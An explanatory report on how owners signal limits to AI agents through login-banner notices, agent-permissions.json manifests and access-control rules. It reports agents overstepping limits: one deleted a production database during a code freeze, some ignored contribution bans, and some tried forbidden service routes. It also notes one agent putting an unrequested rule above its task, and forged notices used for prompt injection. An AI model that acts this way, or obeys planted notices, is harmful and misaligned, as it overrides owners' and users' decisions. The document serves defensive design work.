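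The choice of task probably matters more than the sample size. Nobody suffers if an agent fails to report a server's free disk space, so the agent has little reason to continue when asked to leave. An agent that Marek has told to restore a broken service before the morning meeting has much more reason to continue. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions* (2026) cites a 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during an explicit code freeze, when a company forbids changes to its software. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but owners would want a `deny` notice to prevent cases like this, and the disk-space task can't show whether it would.

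The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the vendors have since replaced all five models used in the login experiment. Nobody appears to have repeated that experiment on the models of late 2026, though several studies have tested newer agents on related kinds of written request, with mixed results.

### Written requests and newer agents

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing `deny`. They gave four agents bugs to fix in open-source projects that ban AI-generated contributions. An agent counted as complying only if it declined and gave the ban as its reason.

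| Agent and model | Ban in the project's own files | Ban quoted in the agent's instruction file | Withdrew after being told of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 29 | 0 of 27 | 4 of 27 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The second column has zeros because agents rarely knew of the ban. Across all the kinds of rule in the study, they opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. A login banner has an advantage here because agents see it without opening a file. But not knowing about the ban can't explain the third column, where agents still almost never declined.

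Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. This fits the last column, where the agent had already written the fix, but not the third, where the agent could have read the ban before it wrote anything. It also doesn't explain why older models gave up the disk-space check so readily.

Differences between the two notices may explain more. Munirathinam's sample banner is a direct instruction to the agent to leave. A contribution policy is usually a rule about what a project accepts, so an agent can fix a bug on its user's computer without breaking the policy, as long as nobody submits the fix. The agents in this study never submitted anything to a real project. They prepared a fix and a description, which the researchers counted as a submission. Some apparent defiance may therefore be an agent doing work that the ban doesn't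 clearly cover. This explanation is weaker for the last column, where the agent had received the exact clause and a request to correct its submission, and GPT-5.5 kept its contribution all 30 times.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol, and found that agents mostly kept to the limits. In one set of tasks, the approved route to a service refused the agent's request, while the documentation listed an older route marked "do not use". This resembles a `deny` notice because the agent has working access and a written request not to use it. Other tasks tempted the agents with an overly powerful access token, a planted instruction and an invented software package. A gate in front of the simulated service blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, and all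 five came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model.

The study was meant to show whether a page of written rules changes this behaviour, but it recorded only five attempts, three without the rules and two with them, which is far too few to compare. An error in Dhuri's script also meant that, in the three sets of tasks that involved the service, agents with the rules and agents with no file always ran behind the gate. Only agents given a neutral file ever ran without the gate, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The low rate of attempts is still encouraging, especially for owners who have a notice but no gate.

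Dhuri's rules also had an unplanned effect on one agent. They required agents to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, but also to do exactly what the task asked, which didn't include the safeguard. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI, running gpt-6.1-sol, followed the safeguard rule, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. So at least one current agent will put a written rule ahead of its task, even when that makes the work worse.

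General progress in AI doesn't seem to ensure that agents will obey a `deny` notice. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, in which a single change made it right to act in one version and wrong in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and a model's skill at completing tasks did little to predict its skill at holding back. A server owner who wants to know whether a notice will work on this year's agents would have to test them with the server's actual notice and a task that someone badly wants done.

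## Published rules for web agents, and what happens when permission and notice disagree

A login banner gives one rule for a whole server. Websites usually need finer rules. An airline, for example, may want to let agents look up seats but not buy tickets unsupervised. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites publish such rules in a file called agent-permissions.json. Like the banner, the file is only a notice that an agent can ignore.

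### What the file contains

A site stores the file at a fixed address, where any agent can look for it. A page can also link to its own file, which replaces the site-wide rules on that page. The file has four parts, and the first two are mandatory.

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | Version, date and author | Last updated in March |
| `resource_rules` | What agents may do with particular elements of a page | Click "Post" at most ten times an hour |
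| `action_guidelines` | Rules in ordinary language, each marked with a term such as MUST or SHOULD NOT | Add "_bot" to the username when creating an account |
| `api` | Interfaces that agents should use instead of the page where possible | The address of the site's documented interface for programs |

A resource rule specifies whether agents may perform an action (the "verb") on the page elements identified by a "selector". Optional modifiers set conditions, such as a rate limit or a person's confirmation. Selectors use the notation of CSS, the language for styling web pages, so web developers already know how to write them.

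Marro and colleagues mention a travel assistant that may check seats but should not pay for a booking without human approval. An airline could express this in two rules:

```
{ "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#check-seats", "allowed": true }

{ "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#payment", "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
```

Here `#check-seats` stands for the airline's seat button and `#payment` for its payment form. If Dana asks her agent to book a flight, it can look through the seats without asking her, but it must ask before it submits the payment form.

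Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library that lets an agent's browser software apply resource rules. The software checks each click or form against the file and blocks any that the rules forbid, even if the model overlooks a rule. As with Munirathinam's interceptor, whoever runs the agent controls this check and can switch it off. But the library only supplies action guidelines as text for the agent's prompt, and the model may not follow them.

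A site needs both resource rules and guidelines. If an airline adds a "rebook and pay" button and forgets to list it in the resource rules, those rules won't stop the agent from pressing it. A guideline such as "MUST NOT pay without the user's confirmation" would cover the new button, provided the model identifies the button as a payment and follows the guideline.

The airline can't check whether the agent asked Dana. It receives the same form from the same session whether she approved the payment or not. If it needs to be sure, it has to ask her itself, for example by sending a code to her phone.

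### How it differs from robots.txt

The model for this proposal is robots.txt, which Martijn Koster introduced in 1994 and which became a formal internet standard in 2022. Sites use this text file to list the parts that crawlers, the programs that fetch pages in bulk for search engines and other uses, should leave alone. Its rules apply to addresses, so the airline could use it to keep an agent off the booking page, but not to let the agent look at seats there while forbidding it to pay, because both happen on the same page.

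Compliance is voluntary in both cases. Marro and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement because small sites couldn't afford it and the methods keep changing. They think robots.txt succeeded because the large search engines had reasons to cooperate with the sites they indexed. Scrapers that want as much data as possible often ignore robots.txt.

Crawlers that collect training data for AI have strained this arrangement. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025) summarizes a 2024 meeting held by the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term technical direction. One participant said that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it." Participants noted several reasons why publishers distrusted AI companies, most often that nobody could monitor whether a company respected a publisher's preferences. Even so, participants broadly agreed to leave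 enforcement, auditing and the identification of crawlers out of the first round of standards work.

Compliance with agent-permissions.json should be somewhat easier to monitor. A company can train a model on an article long after fetching it, and the publisher can't see that happen, but an agent that breaks a rule about clicking does so on the site's own pages. Marro and colleagues argue that a site could therefore stop checking whether a client is automated and check only whether it follows the published rules.

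A site can enforce some rules without knowing whether a person or an agent is using an account. For example, it can block any account that makes more than ten posts an hour. But if people may press a button and agents may not, the site has to know which of them pressed it. It also has to tell people from agents to enforce the rule about usernames, since an account without "_bot" in its name could belong to a person or to an agent that broke the rule.

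### What is known about adoption and compliance

Nobody appears to have published a count of the sites that use agent-permissions.json, or a test of whether agents obey it. Munirathinam notes that the proposal did not include a measurement of compliance. *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, a survey of about 4 million domains by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, found that robots.txt was still the dominant way to state permissions for crawlers, and that permission files written specifically for AI were only emerging, mainly on technology sites.

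An agent also has to fetch the manifest before it can obey it, whereas a login banner appears without being requested. Vercel's *Make your site readable by AI agents* reports the web hosting company's own study, in which agents visited `/.well-known/`, the standard directory for such files, in 234 of 1,033 runs (about 23%). That figure covers every file in the directory. Unless the software around an agent fetches the manifest automatically, most agents would probably never see it.

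Competing formats make this harder. *AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) proposes a different file that lists what agents can do on a site, including which interfaces they may use and at what rate. A developer who wants an agent to respect every site's rules may have to support several formats.

Marro and colleagues expect adoption to come through the software developers use to build agents. If popular frameworks check the file by default, ignoring it takes extra work, and agents that comply are less likely to get blocked. This is plausible for sites that want agents as visitors. Marro and colleagues list online shops as likely adopters and say the file is less suitable for sites that depend on advertising. Amazon is a shop that also sells advertising, which may be why its terms are much stricter than one would expect from a shop that wants sales.

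Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 6 came with an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt. For 16, the Index found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) or how the agent accesses websites. One product, Browser Use, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". The Index collected public statements and didn't test behaviour, so the 6 statements are untested promises. They may also be out of date, because *Further Details*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, describes the Index as a snapshot from 31 December 2025.

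A company's promise about its crawlers may not cover an agent that visits a page at its user's request. According to PPC Land, OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to such visits, and Perplexity takes the same position. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users. A company that regards its agent as the user's browser could also argue that agent-permissions.json does not apply to it, even though Marro and colleagues wrote that file for agents acting on a user's request.

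### When permission and notice disagree

A policy engine's decision and an owner's notice can conflict. Suppose Marek's agent tries to log in to a production server.

| Permission | Notice | Agent using Marek's credentials | Agent with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | It gets in, and the log names Marek | It gets in, and the log can name the agent |
| Yes | Deny | It can get in, and only its cooperation keeps it out | The same, but the owner can remove the agent's permission and leave Marek's in place |
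| No | None | The server refuses it, as it would refuse Marek | The server refuses it, though Marek may have access |
| No | Deny | The server refuses it, and the notice explains why | The server refuses it, and the notice explains why |

The difficult case is an agent that has permission and meets a `deny`. A good rule for it is that a notice may narrow what an agent does but never widen it:

open to the agent = (permitted ∩ delegated) − refused by a notice

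"Permitted" means what the policy engine allows, and "delegated" means what Marek has authorized the agent to do for him. A notice can remove actions from the set that is both permitted and delegated, but it can't add any. The entry `"allowed": true` in the airline's file therefore means only that the airline doesn't object. It doesn't let Dana's agent pay for a flight if she asked it only to compare prices.

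The rule depends on Zhou and Zhang's distinction between information that helps an agent decide and authority to change what the agent may do. In their example, an agent has to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which settles a choice the user had already authorized. A document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy Bob as well. Following that instruction would add a recipient, which only someone with authority over the report can approve.

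A `deny` notice is like the directory entry. It is evidence of the owner's wishes, and the agent can act on it without new authority because nobody needs permission to leave a server alone. A notice inviting the agent to export a customer table is like the request to copy Bob.

Limiting notices to a few fixed words would not remove the need for this rule. Zhou and Zhang describe a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. A "yes" from the wrong source could still send confidential data out of the company. If the Recuse Signal had an `allow` directive that agents treated as approval, it could do similar damage. Munirathinam's specification treats an unknown directive as `deny`, which is safer.

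Some notices include instructions for agents, such as adding "_bot" to a username. These fit the rule if the agent treats them as conditions on something it was already going to do. An agent that needs an account can either create one with the suffix or go without. But it would not have to follow an instruction to create an account the user never wanted. Agents should be similarly careful with the `api` part of the file, because switching to an address run by another company could send the user's data to a new recipient.

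### Forged notices

Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted input because a hostile site could use it for prompt injection. The narrowing rule limits what such an attack can achieve. For example, an attacker might plant a fake `deny` in a log file that Marek's agent reads while repairing the dashboard. The agent would stop and report the notice, and Marek would find that the server's owner never posted it. He would lose some time and the dashboard would still be broken, but the attacker would not have obtained any data or changed any settings.

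The worst effect is then a refused task. That can still be serious if the task was urgent, and an attacker can repeat the trick. But an attacker could do much more with a forged approval if agents accepted approvals from notices.

The harm stays this small only if the agent stops and reports. Dana's agent, trying to explain a colleague's short pay, could compare the records itself or upload the folder to a hosted analysis service. If a forged notice prohibited the comparison, an agent that kept working might upload the folder instead and give salary data to another company. Both actions might be within its authority, but the attacker would have steered it to the worse one. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent look for another plan within its existing authority before asking for more. That is sensible when a policy engine has refused a request, but after an unverified notice, the agent should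 check with its user before trying another route.

A forger might also want to remove a real restriction. Because a page's own manifest replaces the site-wide one, someone who can insert a link into the page could substitute a manifest with no prohibitions. The agent would then act as if the site had none, although it would still be limited to what it had permission and instructions to do. Agents could guard against this by reading both manifests and following the stricter rule, but then a site could no longer relax its general rules for a particular page.

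### Real exceptions

Sometimes a server's owner has approved a job that the server's notice forbids. This exception doesn't conflict with the narrowing rule, because it gives the agent no new permission. The agent's credential already works and Marek has already delegated the job, so the exception only removes one item from the list of refusals.

An exception should come from someone who had the authority to put the item there. If Marek's company runs both the server and the agent, an administrator can record the exception in the agent's configuration. A sentence in the prompt is a poor substitute because anyone who can write to the prompt can claim that the exception was approved.

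If another company owns the server, Marek has to ask that company for permission. The Recuse Signal has optional fields for a contact address, the notice's scope and its expiry date, so the agent can report whom to ask and when the restriction ends. Marek could instead order his agent to ignore the notice, and the agent might well get in. He would then be responsible for overriding the owner's refusal, and the Amazon case has not settled the legal consequences of doing so.

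It is most convenient if the server knows about the exception and does not send the notice to that agent. To do this, the server must recognize the agent. A list of exemptions that names people instead of agents can have the opposite of the intended effect.

### Administrators who see no notice

Munirathinam's version of the signal for Kubernetes, the container platform, has such a list. Before making a requested change, Kubernetes can call a separate program called an admission webhook. Munirathinam's webhook looks up the identity behind the request. If that identity isn't exempt, the webhook either allows the change and attaches the notice as a warning, or blocks the change and returns the notice as the reason.

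Munirathinam tested both modes on a live cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. When an ordinary service account (an identity meant for programs) tried to start a new workload, it got the warning in the first mode and a refusal in the second. An administrator in the exempt group `system:masters` got neither.

The test didn't include an agent using an administrator's credentials, but the design implies that the webhook would send no notice in that case. It would receive the administrator's identity, which is on the exempt list.

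| Who makes the change | Identity the webhook sees | Warning mode | Blocking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program with an ordinary account | Ordinary account | Warning | Refusal |
| An administrator | Administrator | Nothing | Nothing |
| An agent with the administrator's credentials (inferred) | Administrator | Nothing | Nothing |

The notice would therefore reach agents with narrow accounts but not those with an administrator's credentials, which can do the most damage. Even if an administrator-level agent's model was cooperative, it wouldn't learn from the notice that the owner doesn't want automated changes, so it couldn't comply.

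Munirathinam exempted administrators so that the webhook could never lock people out of a cluster they needed to repair. That is a good reason to exempt them from blocking, but not from warnings. Kubernetes could show them the warning and still carry out the change. A human administrator would see an extra line of text, and an agent using the same credentials would have a chance to stop. Administrators who see the line every day will learn to ignore it, but that matters less if the agents still read it.

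Exempting administrators from blocking also exempts their agents, so the blocking mode is not a reliable ban on agents. Kubernetes also lets a change through if the webhook fails. And because an admission webhook checks changes and connections but not reads, an agent could copy out configuration data without triggering a warning or a refusal.

### Turning a notice into a rule

Once the agent has its own identity, the owner can replace the request with a refusal. Suppose the owner wants Marek to be able to change the production server but wants to keep his agent out. In role-based access control, the owner gives the agent a role that lacks the permission:

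| Assignment | Marek | Marek's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role (UA) | Operator | Staging repair |
| Permissions of that role (PA) | Change production, change staging | Change staging |

(Staging is a copy of the system for trying out changes.) The basic model has no way to write "deny". It can only leave a permission out, and permissions from different roles add up. The ban therefore holds only if

("change production", *r*) ∉ PA for every role *r* that the agent holds

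including any permissions a role inherits. If a colleague later gives the agent the operator role to get an urgent job done, the ban disappears without anyone having decided to lift it. A constraint that forbids agents to hold any role with this permission would prevent that.

The company must also prevent the agent from using Marek's permission. GitLab's *Permissions Conventions*, the rules for developers of its software development platform, require permission intersection for an account that acts for a user, so Marek's permission can't make up for one that the agent lacks. For an account that acts with its own permissions, developers must instead check that everyone who can direct it has the necessary access or an explicit delegation. Without that check, Marek's agent could get around the ban by asking a more powerful account to make the change.

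Relationship-based access control can state the ban directly, through a rewrite rule with an exclusion. Using the overlay that Ibrahim and Li designed, the rule would be

may change = people who may change ∪ (delegated agents − barred agents)

The second part means "delegated agents but not barred agents". An agent counts as delegated if it meets the overlay's conditions on scope and delegation. To keep Marek's agent out, the owner adds one tuple, `server:production#barred@marek-agent`. The engine then refuses the agent even though Marek's delegation is still valid, and Marek's own access doesn't change.

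Barring a single agent leaves a gap when agents can delegate to each other. If Marek's agent passes the work to a helper, the engine can still trace a chain from Marek through the barred agent to the helper, which isn't barred. The owner could bar the helper too, but more helpers might follow. A notice that prohibits all automated access is better represented by a barred set that includes every agent.

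The owner can then record a real exception as a relationship too:

may change = people who may change ∪ (delegated agents − (barred agents − excepted agents))

If every agent except Marek's is barred, his still needs a valid delegation to get in. The exception, like a delegation, can have an expiry time. An agent can't create an exception for itself by claiming to have one, as long as it can't write tuples.

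Neither rule works if the agent logs in as Marek. The server then receives these requests:

| Who acts | Identity received | Role rule | Relationship rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek | marek | Allow | Allow |
| His agent, with its own identity | marek-agent | Refuse | Refuse |
| His agent, with his credentials | marek | Allow | Allow |

The role rule fails because the engine looks up Marek's role instead of the agent's. The relationship rule fails because Marek is one of the people allowed to change the server, and the exclusion applies only to delegated agents.

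The owner could limit the credential instead, for example by issuing a token in Marek's name that works only on staging. That would keep the agent out of production if it couldn't get Marek's other credentials.

Websites that publish agent-permissions.json can refuse agents selectively only if they can recognize them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 7 of the 30 agents had published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could check. Six of the 30 used strings like Chrome's and connected from local or residential addresses, much as a person would. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which let a site verify its identity cryptographically before applying a rule.
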